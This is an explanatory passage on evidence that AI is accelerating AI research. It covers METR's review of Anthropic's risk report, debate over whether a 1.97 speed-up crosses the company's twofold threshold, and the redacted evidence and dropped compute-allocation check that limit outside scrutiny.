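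METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and it had seen internal evidence that its critics had not. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the public data also fit quite well with a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-off jump would not speed up progress in later years, so the two readings lead to different forecasts.

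The uncertainty mattered for Anthropic's own safety rules. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the rules set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Existing methods are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based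 on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This conclusion matters a great deal to forecasters, but they now have to take it on trust. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, so even METR never saw this useful figure.
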